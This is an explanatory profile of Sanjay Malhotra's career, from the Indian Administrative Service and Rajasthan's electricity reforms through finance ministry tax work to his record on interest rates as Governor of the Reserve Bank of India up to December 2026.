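# Sanjay Malhotra: career from the Indian Administrative Service to Governor of the Reserve Bank of India

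## Education, service in Rajasthan and the power sector, up to 2022

Sanjay Malhotra is the 26th Governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank. His three-year term began on 11 December 2024, according to the RBI's *Shri Sanjay Malhotra takes over as RBI Governor* (2024). By then he had spent more than three decades in the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the permanent civil service whose officers fill most senior posts in India's state and central governments. Trained as a computer scientist, he worked for many years in the government of Rajasthan, a state in north-west India, and then held two national posts in electricity before moving to the finance ministry in 2022.

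### The civil service and the central bank

Recruits enter the IAS through a national examination. The government then assigns each of them to a cadre, the state where they will serve, and they are permanently identified by their batch, or year of entry. Malhotra belongs to the Rajasthan cadre and the 1990 batch. Officers start in their state and later alternate between it and the central government in New Delhi. The central ranks rise from deputy secretary through joint secretary and additional secretary to secretary, the most senior civil servant in a department. In a state, a principal secretary commonly runs a department. A secretary can also come from outside the IAS. A list of secretaries from the central personnel department, DoPT, shows IAS officers in charge of food processing, housing and home affairs, and a scientist in charge of health research.

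The RBI does more than many central banks. In *Reserve Bank of India's role in India's growth and navigating global challenges*, an address at Princeton University, Malhotra (2026) listed its duties as monetary policy, currency, foreign exchange, the supervision of banks and payment systems, and managing the debt of the central and state governments. Since 2016 the RBI has aimed to keep inflation at 4%, with a band of two percentage points on either side. Its main tool is the repo rate, the interest rate at which it lends to banks for short periods. A higher repo rate makes borrowing more expensive across the economy and so tends to slow price rises. The six-member Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which the governor chairs, sets the rate by vote.

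### Education

Malhotra earned a degree in computer science and engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur in 1989, and later a Master in Public Policy from Princeton. Some profiles present the two degrees as consecutive. The Free Press Journal's *Know Educational Qualifications Of New RBI Governor Sanjay Malhotra*, for instance, places Princeton directly after Kanpur and before the civil service examination.

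Malhotra went to Princeton after some 18 years as an official. In a 2026 address he recalled spending 11 months there in 2008-09, and the notice for the talk, Princeton University's *The Reserve Bank of India's Role in India's Growth and Navigating Global Challenges* (2026), gives his graduating class as 2009. The length of his stay also fits Princeton's Master in Public Policy, a one-year course for people in mid-career. His courses began with basic economics. One of his teachers was Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, whose lessons on monetary policy and communication proved more useful than Malhotra had expected.

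### Posts before the finance ministry

The outline of Malhotra's career is clear, but many of the dates are not. IIT Kanpur's *Fifty-Eighth Convocation* (2025) dates the start of his career in the Indian government's bureaucracy to 2000. This must mean the central government, because the same text mentions earlier work in Rajasthan. Indian Masterminds' *A Legacy of Reform as IAS Sanjay Malhotra Takes the Helm at the RBI*, an admiring profile on a civil service news site, gives a fuller sequence. The Secretariat's *Bureautrack* lists his ranks without dates.

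| Dates | Post | How firm the dates are |
|---|---|---|
| From 1990 | IAS officer in various Rajasthan departments | Year of entry firm; individual posts undated |
| Undated | District collector and district magistrate, the official in charge of a district | Rank listed by The Secretariat |
| 2000 to 2003 | Private secretary to the junior minister for space, then to the junior minister for small industries | Indian Masterminds and IIT Kanpur agree |
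| After 2003 | Project coordinator, United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) | Start and end uncertain |
| 2003 to 2018 or 2020 | Rajasthan's departments of mines, commercial taxes, finance, information technology and energy | Start agreed, end disputed; order of posts unclear |
| 2008 to 2009 | Study at Princeton | Firm |
| 2020 | Additional secretary, Ministry of Power | Year firm; still in post in early November |
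| From 9 November 2020 | Chairman and managing director, REC Limited | Start firm |

The date of the UN posting is the hardest to establish. Indian Masterminds puts it directly after the job with the two ministers, while IIT Kanpur says only that it fell between 2003 and 2020. The official RBI biography mentions a stint with a UN agency but gives no further details. Malhotra held the rank of deputy secretary at UNIDO, which suggests he was there early in that period, because an officer of the 1990 batch would normally have risen above that rank within a few years.

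### Why Rajasthan's electricity distributors lost money

For his time in Rajasthan, profiles most often credit Malhotra with work on electricity distribution. Three state-owned companies, based in Jaipur, Ajmer and Jodhpur, buy power in bulk and sell it to homes, farms and factories at prices set by a regulator. By the middle of the 2010s they were close to collapse. According to figures in the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit on Implementation of Ujwal DISCOM Assurance Yojana in Rajasthan* (2024), they recovered only about 70% of the cost of supplying electricity in 2014-15. That year's shortfall was about 125 billion rupees, and by September 2015 they owed 805 billion.

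Price was part of the trouble. *Politics, Procurement, Bail-Out and Buy-In* (Sareen, 2017), a study based on 30 interviews with experts in Jaipur, describes how governments of both main parties kept power cheap for farmers, a large bloc of voters. Farmers with meters paid 0.90 rupees per unit after subsidy. In 2009 the state's chief minister froze farm tariffs for five years, then approved purchases of power from private producers at up to 9.03 rupees per unit.

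The companies also lost much of the electricity they bought. The standard measure is aggregate technical and commercial loss, which the *Rajasthan State Electricity Distribution Management Responsibility Act, 2016* defines as the difference between the energy that enters the distribution system and the energy for which the company is paid. Suppose 100 units enter the system and the company bills for 80, because wires and transformers waste some and thieves take some. If customers pay 95% of the money billed, the company is paid for 76 units and its loss is 24%. Rajasthan's loss in 2013-14 was nearly 27%.

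Sareen found reasons to doubt that an energetic official could fix the second problem with better equipment and stricter billing. Engineers tended to be more loyal to the local legislator than to their own managing director, and during one of the interviews a politician telephoned a senior company official, apparently to demand the transfer of a field employee. In the late 1990s P.N. Bhandari, chairman of the old state electricity board, more than doubled its monthly revenue, partly by selling connections to better-off farmers at full cost, but the government moved him to another post as elections approached.

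In November 2015 the central government launched a rescue scheme for electricity distributors, the Ujwal DISCOM Assurance Yojana (UDAY). A participating state would take over 75% of its distributors' debt. In return, the distributors would cut their losses to 15% and close the gap between cost and revenue by 2018-19. Rajasthan was the first state to join.

### The three changes and their results

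An IIT Kanpur profile credits Malhotra, as principal secretary for energy in Rajasthan, with an instrumental part in three changes: private franchisees for distribution in four towns, public-private partnerships in transmission, and new methods of metering, billing and collection. Sinha reported in *Sanjay Malhotra IAS given addl charge as Chairman- RREC, Jaipur* that Malhotra, while principal secretary, was also running the state transmission company and had now become chairman of the renewable energy corporation. None of these accounts dates the energy post, so it is hard to tell which decisions were made during Malhotra's time there.

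Under a franchise, the state company keeps its licence and the regulator still controls customers' tariffs, but a private operator handles a city's electricity repairs, metering, billing and collection. The operator pays for the power that flows into the area and earns only what it collects, so it loses money on every stolen or unbilled unit. This gives it a financial reason to reduce losses, which a salaried engineer does not have. CESC, a utility from Kolkata, took over electricity distribution in Kota on 1 September 2016 for twenty years, and also runs the franchises in Bharatpur and Bikaner. Tata Power runs the one in Ajmer.

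The results are mixed. In late 2020, T&D India, a trade publication, put transmission and distribution losses at 20.4% in Kota and 14.4% in Bikaner. It gave 12.3% for the smallest area, evidently Bharatpur, although the article repeats Kota's name. Four years after the handover, Kota was well above UDAY's 15% target, even though these figures leave out unpaid bills, which the target counts. Without the loss rates from before each handover, the figures do not show how much CESC reduced losses. CESC also lost 320 million rupees on the three cities between April and September 2020, down from 560 million in the same months of 2019.

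Ajmer looks better, according to its operator, Tata Power. The company's chief executive, Praveer Sinha, said that technical and commercial losses there had dropped from 17% to 8%, in remarks published by Tax Management India. He was arguing for more private participation in the state at the time and had an obvious interest in showing an improvement.

Even a successful franchise leaves most of the problem unsolved. Cities have more paying customers and fewer subsidised pumps than the countryside, and Sareen warned of a two-track system with private operators in urban areas. In the Jodhpur company's territory, farms accounted for 55% of sales in 2014-15.

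Transmission lines and substations carry high-voltage power over long distances from power stations to local distributors. Rajasthan needs a lot of them because the state is large, thinly populated and far from the coalfields. In a public-private partnership, a company finances and builds a line and recovers its money through charges over many years, so a state with indebted utilities doesn't have to raise all the capital at once. These partnerships affect the distributors' losses indirectly at best, because a new line doesn't address theft or cheap farm power. Indian Masterminds asserts that the partnerships improved efficiency and lowered operating costs, but offers no figures. The network was also growing well before the energy reforms of these years could have had much effect. According to Sareen, it grew from 17,325 km of lines in 2001 to 32,515 km in 2015.

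To locate its losses, an electricity distributor has to compare readings from meters on each feeder (the line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood or a group of villages), on the transformers along it, and at customers' premises. Shortly before August 2016, the chairman of Rajasthan's distributors issued a series of orders on tracking and reducing losses. They made named staff responsible for individual rural feeders, assigned a vigilance squad to pursue theft, and required managers to act wherever losses exceeded 15%.

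Indian Masterminds states that Malhotra's innovations raised revenue collection and reduced theft, but the Comptroller and Auditor General of India found that the three companies as a whole could not curb theft or inefficient billing between 2015 and 2021. Only the Ajmer company met a yearly target for transmission and distribution losses, and only in 2019-20. The auditors mainly blamed slow work on meters. By March 2021 the companies had put meters on fewer than 2% of distribution transformers, and they counted 9,018 of their 29,096 feeders as metered even though those feeders had no dedicated meter.

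| Measure | Before or at the start of UDAY | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Debt of the three distributors | 805 billion rupees (September 2015) | 483 billion (March 2020), then 528 billion (March 2021) |
| Yearly interest bill | 83 billion rupees (2014-15) | 90 billion (2020-21) |
| Subsidy the state owed them | 0.16 billion rupees (April 2015) | 175 billion (March 2021) |
| Technical and commercial loss, Jodhpur | 29.6% (2015-16) | 30.9% to 38.0% (2018-21) |
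| Technical and commercial loss, Jaipur and Ajmer | Higher than in 2020-21 | 25.2% and 21.6% (2020-21) |

In October 2016 Piyush Goyal, then the power minister, predicted that Rajasthan's electricity distributors could be the first in India to turn around, as PV Tech's *India's worst performing Discom could be first to turn profit in 2017* (2016) reported. The Jaipur and Ajmer companies closed the gap between cost and revenue in 2017-18, and Jaipur did so again two years later. Ajmer did not repeat it that year, and the Jodhpur company never closed its gap.

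It would be unfair to blame Malhotra alone for these problems. The audit runs to March 2021, after he had left for Delhi, and some of the worst figures result from the state's failure to pay promised subsidies, which better metering could not have fixed. He also deserves only part of the credit for the franchises, the reform with the most visible results. They depended on a state cabinet willing to let private companies in, money from two operators, and a national rescue that had just removed much of the old debt.

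### The power ministry and REC

Malhotra moved to the central Ministry of Power in 2020 as additional secretary, one rank below the top. The ministry's staff page, updated on 6 November that year, lists his responsibilities as transmission, distribution, reforms and restructuring, and national electricity and tariff policy. According to IIT Kanpur, Malhotra was deeply involved in privatising the distribution utilities of the union territories. The central government administers these territories directly, so the ministry could go further there than Rajasthan had in four towns, where franchisees ran the networks for a fixed period on the state company's behalf. Privatisation transfers the utility itself, or a controlling share of it, to a private owner.

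Malhotra became chairman and managing director of REC Limited on 9 November 2020, according to Business Standard's *Sanjay Malhotra* (2024). REC, formerly the Rural Electrification Corporation, is a state-controlled lender that raises money from investors and lends it for power stations, transmission lines and distribution networks. State utilities are among its main customers, and their finances are its main risk, because a distributor that cannot collect its bills will eventually struggle to repay its loans. Malhotra had dealt with this problem in Rajasthan on the borrower's side and now faced it as a lender. The interests of borrowers and lenders can differ. In the Rajasthan rescue, the auditors criticised the state for leaving expensive loans from financial institutions on the distributors' books, which meant the companies kept paying interest to those lenders.

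Heading REC also made Malhotra chairman of its consulting subsidiary. According to IIT Kanpur, Malhotra was still heading REC after becoming financial services secretary in the finance ministry in February 2022.

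## Financial services secretary and revenue secretary, 2022 to 2024

Malhotra spent almost three years in two departments of the finance ministry. The Department of Financial Services looks after the government's interests in state-owned banks and insurers. The Department of Revenue manages direct taxes, such as income tax, and indirect taxes, such as customs duty and the goods and services tax (GST), India's national consumption tax. It also handles much of the government's work against money laundering.

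Malhotra joined the Department of Financial Services in February 2022. That October he moved to the Department of Revenue as an officer on special duty, some weeks before its secretary, Tarun Bajaj, retired. He succeeded Bajaj on 1 December 2022, according to Deccan Herald's *Sanjay Malhotra takes charge as Revenue Secretary* (2022).

### Financial services and the sale of LIC shares

On 16 February 2022 the government nominated Malhotra to the RBI's central board (Reserve Bank of India, *Shri Sanjay Malhotra, Secretary, Department of Financial Services, nominated*, 2022). The same day, a Ministry of Finance notification (2022) made him a director of State Bank of India, a state-owned lender that the RBI regulates. The RBI seat came with the post of financial services secretary, and his successor, Vivek Joshi, took it over on 15 November (Reserve Bank of India, *Shri Vivek Joshi, Secretary,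 Department of Financial Services, nominated*, 2022). The central board governs the RBI but does not set the repo rate, so Malhotra had no vote on monetary policy during his nine months there.

The biggest event in his field in 2022 was the stock market debut of Life Insurance Corporation (LIC), the state-owned company that dominates Indian insurance. The Department of Investment and Public Asset Management (DIPAM), a separate part of the finance ministry that sells the government's shareholdings, ran the sale, although profiles sometimes credit Malhotra with it. DIPAM's secretary, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, announced the terms, according to Outlook Business' *LIC Share Sale Right-Sized To Make It Sail Through*. DIPAM also answered Parliament's questions about the price and timing in the Ministry of Finance's *Launching of LIC IPO in Volatile Market Conditions* (2022).

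Malhotra's visible role in the LIC share sale was helping to defend its terms. The government sold 3.5% of the company, though the market regulator normally requires large companies to offer at least 5%. Critics also thought the price was low, at 1.1 times LIC's embedded value, an actuarial estimate of what an insurer is worth to its shareholders. At a briefing covered in Outlook Business' *Finance Ministry, Sebi To Take Call On Relaxation*, Malhotra argued that the usual rules did not fit a company of LIC's size, and that an old insurer has less room to grow than a new one. He had been in the job for less than three months when the sale opened on 4 May, and the valuation used figures from September 2021, before he started.

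Investors bid for 2.95 times the LIC shares on offer, according to ZEE5's *LIC share allotment on May 12, market listing on May 17* (2022). The government raised about 206 billion rupees, a record for an Indian company's first share offering. It still owned 96.5% of LIC in March 2025, and the regulator had given it until May 2027 to raise the public's share to 10%, Business Today (2025) reported.

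### What a revenue secretary can decide

Much of a revenue secretary's work is advisory. Officials prepare tax proposals for the annual Budget, the finance minister (Nirmala Sitharaman throughout these years) chooses among them, and Parliament votes the changes into law.

GST works differently because the central government and the states share it. The GST Council, made up of central and state ministers, recommends the rates. A decision needs three quarters of the votes and the central government has a third, so neither it nor the states can decide alone. The revenue secretary is the Council's secretary and prepares its business, but has no vote.

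A secretary has more freedom in administration. The revenue department supervises the officers who investigate and bill taxpayers, and the government can extend some laws by notification, without a new vote in Parliament.

### Income tax, capital gains and the windfall tax

In Rediff's *Sanjay Malhotra New RBI Governor* (2024), the news agency PTI described the implementation of the new income tax regime as the highlight of Malhotra's time as revenue secretary. The regime, which Parliament created in 2020, offers lower rates to people who give up most deductions, such as those for rent and savings schemes. The Budget of February 2023, two months after Malhotra took charge, made it the default and raised the income on which people paid no tax from 500,000 to 700,000 rupees a year. The July 2024 Budget widened the lower tax bands. The biggest increase in the tax-free level came after he had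 left, when the February 2025 Budget raised it to 1.2 million rupees.

Work on simplifying the Income-tax Act of 1961 also began during his tenure. Parliament passed a replacement in August 2025, and it took effect on 1 April 2026.

The July 2024 Budget also changed the tax on capital gains, the profits people make when they sell assets. It raised the rate on shares held for a year or less from 15% to 20%, and set a single rate of 12.5% for most assets held longer. That was up from 10% for shares and down from 20% for property, but the Budget also abolished indexation, which had let owners adjust the purchase price for inflation before calculating their profit.

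Suppose someone sells a flat for 10 million rupees that they bought for 5 million, and adjusting for inflation raises the purchase price to 8 million. The old rule taxed the remaining 2 million gain at 20%, or 400,000 rupees, while the new rule taxed the full 5 million gain at 12.5%, or 625,000. After an outcry from property owners, the government amended the bill in August to let resident individuals who had bought property before 23 July 2024 calculate the tax both ways and pay the smaller amount.

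PTI also listed the end of the windfall tax on oil among the events of Malhotra's tenure. The government had introduced the tax in July 2022, while he was still financial services secretary, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up oil prices. It applied to crude oil produced in India and to fuel exports, and the government revised the rates about every two weeks. By the time the government abolished the tax on 2 December 2024, cheaper oil had brought the rates down to zero, so the decision cost it almost nothing.

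### The 28% tax on online gaming

The gaming tax caused a much longer fight. According to EY, until October 2023, companies that ran games of skill for money, such as rummy and fantasy cricket, paid 18% GST on their platform fee, the part of players' money they kept. Betting and gambling were taxed at 28% of the whole stake. The companies argued that a game of skill is not gambling.

Tax officers disagreed, and on 23 September 2022 they sent the rummy company Gameskraft a notice for about 210 billion rupees. Verdictum's *Online Gaming Platforms Are Suppliers Of Actionable Claims In Betting & Gambling* reported that the company's revenue over the five years in question was about 46.5 billion rupees. Malhotra inherited the dispute when he later became revenue secretary.

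In July 2023 the GST Council decided to tax the full value of bets at 28%, whether a game depends on skill or chance. Parliament amended the law, and the new rules took effect on 1 October, according to Deloitte. The tax applies to players' deposits. The table shows the difference on a deposit of 100 rupees. Fees usually ran from 5% to 15% of deposits, according to NewsX.

| What the tax applies to | Rate | Tax on a 100-rupee deposit |
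|---|---|---|
| A platform fee of 5 rupees | 18% | 0.90 rupees |
| A platform fee of 10 rupees | 18% | 1.80 rupees |
| A platform fee of 15 rupees | 18% | 2.70 rupees |
| A platform fee of 10 rupees | 28% | 2.80 rupees |
| The full deposit | 28% | 28 rupees |

With a 10-rupee fee on a 100-rupee deposit, the tax rises more than fifteenfold. The higher rate accounts for only one rupee of the increase, and the rest comes from taxing the deposit instead of the fee. A company that keeps 10 rupees of each 100 deposited cannot pay 28 rupees in tax from its own revenue, so it has to pass the cost on to players or close.

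The industry objected most strongly to demands for past years, when companies had charged players on the assumption that only the fee was taxable. They could not collect the difference later. By December 2023 tax officers had sent 71 notices to online gaming companies and casinos, for a total of 1.12 trillion rupees, according to Outlook Business' *GST on Online Games Explained*. Companies called the demands insurmountable, according to Inc42's *Following Dream11, Online Gaming Cos Move Court Over Tax Demand*. Some had already cut staff, and a few had closed.

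The companies argued that the 28% rate should apply only from October 2023. The government replied that the amendments only clarified existing law, under which anyone who stakes money on an uncertain outcome is betting, however much skill the game takes. The Karnataka High Court had sided with Gameskraft in May 2023, but the Supreme Court accepted the government's position on 27 May 2026 (Outlook Respawn, *SC Upholds 28% GST on Online Money Gaming, Fantasy, Casinos*, 2026). The judges added that commercial hardship does not make a tax unconstitutional. In July the companies asked the court to review its decision (webindia123, *Online gaming firms move Supreme Court seeking review of verdict*, 2026).

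The judgment did give them some relief on the amounts. It told tax officers to apply the deposit rule to past years too, and under that rule winnings do not count as a new deposit if the player stakes them again without withdrawing them (exchange4media, *SC verdict resets Rs 2.5 lakh cr gaming GST exposure*). By October 2026 officers had recalculated the demands on Dream11, Gameskraft and Games24x7 and cut them by 75% (Tupikova, 2026, *India Cuts GST Demands on Dream11, Gameskraft and Games24x7 by 75%*). *India Cuts Gaming GST Demands by ₹52,915 Crore* (Mitic, 2026) put the reduction at 529 billion rupees, which implies that the three companies still owe about 176 billion.

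For online games, the tax now matters mainly for those old bills. Parliament banned online money gaming in August 2025, and the ban took effect in May 2026. The rate for whatever remains legal has since risen to 40%, according to BDO India's *Supreme Court GST ruling may pressure margins, survival of gaming firms*.

Entrepreneur India's *4 Things to Know About Sanjay Malhotra, the 26th Governor of RBI* (2024) lists the gaming tax among the long-pending questions that Malhotra helped to settle. The ministers on the GST Council chose the rate, but Malhotra was the Council's secretary at the time, and he ran the revenue department when most of the tax notices went out.

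### Crypto businesses and the money-laundering law

Malhotra's department had a more direct hand in the rule on cryptocurrency. On 7 March 2023 a notification from the Ministry of Finance (2023), which a director in the Department of Revenue signed, extended the Prevention of Money-laundering Act to five kinds of business:

- exchanging crypto assets for ordinary money;
- exchanging one crypto asset for another;
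- transferring them;
- keeping them safe for customers;
- providing financial services for the sale of new ones.

The Act already allowed the government to add activities in this way, so Parliament did not have to vote. Companies in these businesses became "reporting entities", like banks. They have to verify their customers' identities, report suspicious transactions, and register with the Financial Intelligence Unit, the ministry's office for tracking suspicious money.

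In July 2022 Sitharaman told Parliament that the RBI wanted a much stricter policy, a ban on cryptocurrencies, because it thought they could destabilise the country's money and public finances (Business Standard, 2022). She argued that neither a ban nor regulation would work without other countries' cooperation, since crypto moves easily across borders, according to BW Businessworld.

Registration made crypto businesses visible to investigators but did not settle crypto's legal status. The notification did not declare crypto legal tender, protect investors against losses, or rule out a later ban, and a general law on crypto was still pending. Entrepreneur India described the ministry under Malhotra as trying to bring crypto into the mainstream, which reads too much into an anti-money-laundering rule.

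By 9 March 2026, 54 companies had registered and the Financial Intelligence Unit had ordered the takedown of 53 unregistered exchanges, according to Conventus Law. The unit replaced its original guidelines with a fuller set in January 2026 (AZB & Partners, 2026).

### The Financial Action Task Force evaluation

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members review one another, rating each country's laws and, separately, how well they work in practice. FATF published India's results on 19 September 2024 in *India's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*.

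| Laws and rules (40 recommendations) | India | Effectiveness (11 goals) | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 11 | High | 0 |
| Largely compliant | 26 | Substantial | 6 |
| Partially compliant | 3 | Moderate | 5 |
| Non-compliant | 0 | Low | 0 |

India also went into "regular follow-up", which means it reports back after three years. According to Tax Management India's *FATF lauds India's efforts to implement measures to tackle illicit finance* (2024), the government called this the highest category. In March 2025 the government told the upper house of Parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025), that ratings of compliant or largely compliant on 37 of 40 points showed that its measures were effective. However, those 37 ratings are for laws and rules. India's results on effectiveness were good but weaker, and the assessors pointed to a backlog of money-laundering cases in the courts and too few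 completed prosecutions for terrorist financing. They also found that supervision of crypto businesses was at an early stage 18 months after the notification.

One of the three weak ratings concerned non-profit organisations. FATF expects governments to target the groups at real risk of abuse by terrorists and leave others alone. In *India* (2024), Amnesty International accused the government of emphasising FATF's praise and ignoring this criticism. Amnesty is hardly a neutral observer, since it closed its Indian operation in 2020 after the authorities froze its bank accounts, but FATF's rating supports it on this point.

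Entrepreneur India credits Malhotra with leading India through the evaluation. A government release from June 2024, which TaxTMI republished, credits the Department of Revenue with the leading role over two years. Malhotra headed the department for most of that time and was still its head when the final report came out. The work also needed many other agencies, and Vivek Aggarwal, an additional secretary, presented the results to the press.

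### Stability and the "golden goose"

In February 2024 Malhotra told The Indian Express that people should not expect major tax changes in every Budget. He said the government had already changed corporate tax in 2019 and personal income tax in 2023, and that "tax certainty and stability is also very important". Five months later the government rewrote the capital gains tax. Malhotra may have advised against the change or helped to design it, but the decision was the minister's.

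Malhotra made his best-known remark on tax on 4 December 2024, in a speech to the Directorate of Revenue Intelligence, which investigates smuggling and customs fraud. He told its officers to go after the masterminds of smuggling rackets but to be "very careful" with traders and businesses. He said some disputes are technical and depend on which customs category a product belongs to. If a whole industry has used the category with the lower duty, it can face enormous bills when the tax office changes its view. *Don't Kill Golden Goose Chasing Smuggling Masterminds* (Kumar, 2024) reports his warning that officers who damage an industry to collect a little more revenue also lose the future tax on its income, and so risk killing the golden goose. The Ministry of Finance's blander official account, *Revenue Secretary Shri Sanjay Malhotra inaugurates 67th Foundation Day* (2024), mentions a balance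 between enforcement and legitimate trade, and adds that he urged the agency to use machine learning and artificial intelligence to detect offences.

Companies and individuals were increasingly complaining of "tax terrorism" at the time, according to ThePrint, so the speech addressed a real grievance. It is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the gaming notices, which likewise began as a dispute over classification. One of them was for more than four times the company's revenue. In the department's defence, the Supreme Court later agreed with its reading of the law, and a secretary cannot simply waive tax he believes is due. But his officers had calculated the original demands by a method that, for the three largest companies, produced bills four times as high as the court's method did.

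Malhotra had little time to turn the advice into practice. Five days after the speech, the government named him governor of the RBI.

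## Appointment as governor and the record on interest rates, December 2024 to December 2026

The Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, which the prime minister chairs, named Malhotra governor on 9 December 2024, a day before Shaktikanta Das completed six years in the post. Malhotra's three-year term ends in December 2027 unless the government extends it, as it did Das's in 2021.

When Das left, slow growth was a reason to cut interest rates, but high inflation was a reason to keep them high. In July to September 2024 the economy grew 5.4% from a year earlier, its slowest pace in almost two years. Inflation reached 6.21% in October, above the top of the RBI's target band. The repo rate had stood at 6.50% since February 2023, and ministers had begun to complain in public. In November Piyush Goyal, by then commerce minister, called for a cut and argued that the RBI should disregard food prices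 when setting rates. Sitharaman said bank loans needed to become more affordable. At Das's last meeting, on 6 December, the MPC voted four to two to keep the rate unchanged.

### Fears for the RBI's independence

Critics of the appointment worried less about Malhotra's competence than about his having come from the government. Governments tend to like low interest rates, which speed up growth and make state debt cheaper. Malhotra had worked for the finance minister until that week, and she and a colleague had just asked for lower rates. The government also appoints the RBI's governor and the three outside members of the MPC, and the RBI Act lets it issue directions to the bank after consulting the governor. The governor's term is short and renewable, so a governor who hopes for a second one has a reason to avoid quarrels with the government.

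Duvvuri Subbarao faced the same suspicion in 2008, when he moved to the RBI directly from the post of finance secretary. In his memoir, *Who Moved My Interest Rate?*, he recalled the view that the government had sent him to carry out its wishes. He raised rates 13 times in 2010 and 2011. In October 2012, after he refused to cut them, the finance minister, P. Chidambaram, said the government would "walk alone" in pursuit of growth if it had to. Das had also been a finance ministry official, and he kept the repo rate at 6.50% for his last 22 months as governor.

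Defenders of Malhotra's appointment could therefore argue that officials change once they reach the RBI, because the public then blames them for inflation. This is a reasonable argument, but it is based on only two governors. Both also held firm when inflation was high, and a government facing public anger over prices may mind a strict central bank less than its ministers claim.

Many analysts thought the appointment made a rate cut in February 2025 more likely. They mostly expected a short series of cuts totalling perhaps half a percentage point.

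### From 6.50% to 5.25%

The MPC has met 12 times under Malhotra. The table gives changes in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

| Date | Change | Repo rate | Vote | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2025 | −25 | 6.25% | 6–0 | Inflation falling towards 4%, growth slower |
| 9 April 2025 | −25 | 6.00% | 6–0 | Cheaper food, risks to growth from trade tensions |
| 6 June 2025 | −50 | 5.50% | 5–1 | Inflation below 4%, early support for growth |
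| 6 August 2025 | None | 5.50% | 6–0 | Earlier cuts still taking effect |
| 1 October 2025 | None | 5.50% | 6–0 | Earlier cuts still taking effect, trade uncertain |
| 5 December 2025 | −25 | 5.25% | 6–0 | Very low inflation |
| 6 February, April, 5 June and 5 August 2026 | None | 5.25% | 6–0 in February and August | Firm growth, wait for a clearer view of inflation |
| 7 October 2026 | +25 | 5.50% | 6–0 | Oil, a weak monsoon, tighter global finance |
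| 4 December 2026 | +50 | 6.00% | No split in the governor's statement | Inflation above 6% and spreading |

The analysts correctly predicted the February cut but greatly underestimated the total reduction, which came to 125 basis points. Inflation fell much faster than they or the RBI had expected. The change of governor alone does not explain the first cut. Of the four members who had voted to hold rates in December 2024, Das and deputy governor Michael Patra had left by February, but the other two stayed and changed their votes.

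The only vote against a rate decision came in June 2025, when Saugata Bhattacharya, an outside member, wanted a cut of 25 basis points instead of 50. On the same day the RBI announced that it would lower the cash reserve ratio, the share of deposits that banks must keep with it, from 4% to 3% in four steps, which gave banks more money to lend.

Outlook Money, citing the MPC's minutes, reported that inflation had fallen to 0.3% by October 2025, the lowest in the price series then in use, mainly because food prices were falling. Growth was also strong, at 8.2% in the July to September quarter. Malhotra voted for another cut in December. According to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Governor Voted For Rate Cut On Benign Inflation, Risks To Growth*, he reasoned that demand was putting very little pressure on prices, so real interest rates needed to be lower. The real rate, which is the interest rate minus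 inflation, was high, at 5.2%, with the repo rate at 5.50% and inflation at 0.3%.

In hindsight, this cut is the easiest to question because food prices can rise again as quickly as they fall, but nobody on the committee argued against it at the time. Bhattacharya thought the cuts had moved policy from mildly restrictive to balanced and wanted later decisions to depend on the data, according to The Week's *RBI's neutral stance to enable actions according to evolving situation* (2025). The MPC announces a "stance" with each decision to hint at the next one. Ram Singh, another outside member, preferred to change the stance from neutral to accommodative, which points towards more cuts, according to the resolution from the Reserve Bank of India (2025).

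In a Reuters poll cited by Business Today (2025), most economists expected a pause through 2026 after the December cut, but the pause lasted ten months.

### Why the committee raised rates in 2026

In February 2026 the RBI expected inflation of 4.0% in April to June and 4.2% in July to September, according to News On AIR's *RBI keeps policy repo rate unchanged at 5.25 percent* (2026). Actual inflation was 4.83% in August, 5.54% in September and 6.09% in October.

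Oil was one cause, as conflict had disrupted supplies and made fuel expensive, though prices had eased somewhat by December. Food was another, because El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that often weakens India's monsoon, brought a poor rainy season. Malhotra said in his December statement that early estimates put the summer harvest below the previous year's and that farmers were behind with winter sowing (The Indian Awaaz, *Text of Policy Statement of RBI Governor*, 2026). Mazumdar's *Inflation-Led Outsized Hike* (2026) cited a World Meteorological Organization report that El Niño was almost certain to last until March 2027.

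The MPC disagreed mainly about whether these increases would spread to other prices, since a central bank can't fix a shortage of oil or rain. More expensive diesel raises the cost of moving goods, firms pass this on to customers, and workers who expect higher prices ask for higher pay. Economists call these second-round effects and look for them in core inflation, which leaves out food and fuel. According to BasisPoint Insight's *December Rate Hike a Live Option After Hawkish MPC Minutes* (2026), Singh and Nagesh Kumar, the third outside member, pointed to low core inflation at the August meeting as a sign that demand was not the problem, while Bhattacharya warned about second-round effects.

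The committee's decision to wait looks poorly timed in retrospect. In August it held the rate and lowered its inflation forecast for the financial year, as Outlook Money (2026) reported. It then raised the forecast from 5.0% to 5.2% in October and to 5.3% in December. Outside forecasters did little better. After reading the August minutes, the research firm QuantEco expected no change in October and considered December the earliest likely date for an increase.

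All six members voted for the October rise, the first since February 2023. The committee also adopted a stance of "calibrated tightening", which Malhotra said meant that the next step could only be another rise or a pause, according to The New Indian Express' *RBI raises repo rate by 25 bps to 5.50%* (2026). Kumar and Singh would have kept the neutral stance. EconoTimes' *RBI Minutes Show Two Members Favored Neutral Stance After Rate Hike* (2026) gives their reasons: Kumar still thought the problem was supply, and Singh feared that talk of large increases would put people off buying cars and homes and slow business investment. Poonam Gupta, a deputy governor, wanted to act early because rate changes take time to affect prices. Malhotra pointed to the growing share of items in the price index with inflation above 4%.

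That evidence has held up fairly well. Core inflation rose from 3.7% at the beginning of the year to 4.5% in October, according to Business Today's *RBI MPC* (2026), but it is still well below headline inflation, so Kumar was right that food and fuel account for much of the problem. Headline inflation is also high partly because food was unusually cheap a year earlier. If prices rise by 0.3% in one year and 6.09% in the next, they rise by about 6.4% over the two years, or 3.2% a year, which is below the RBI's target.

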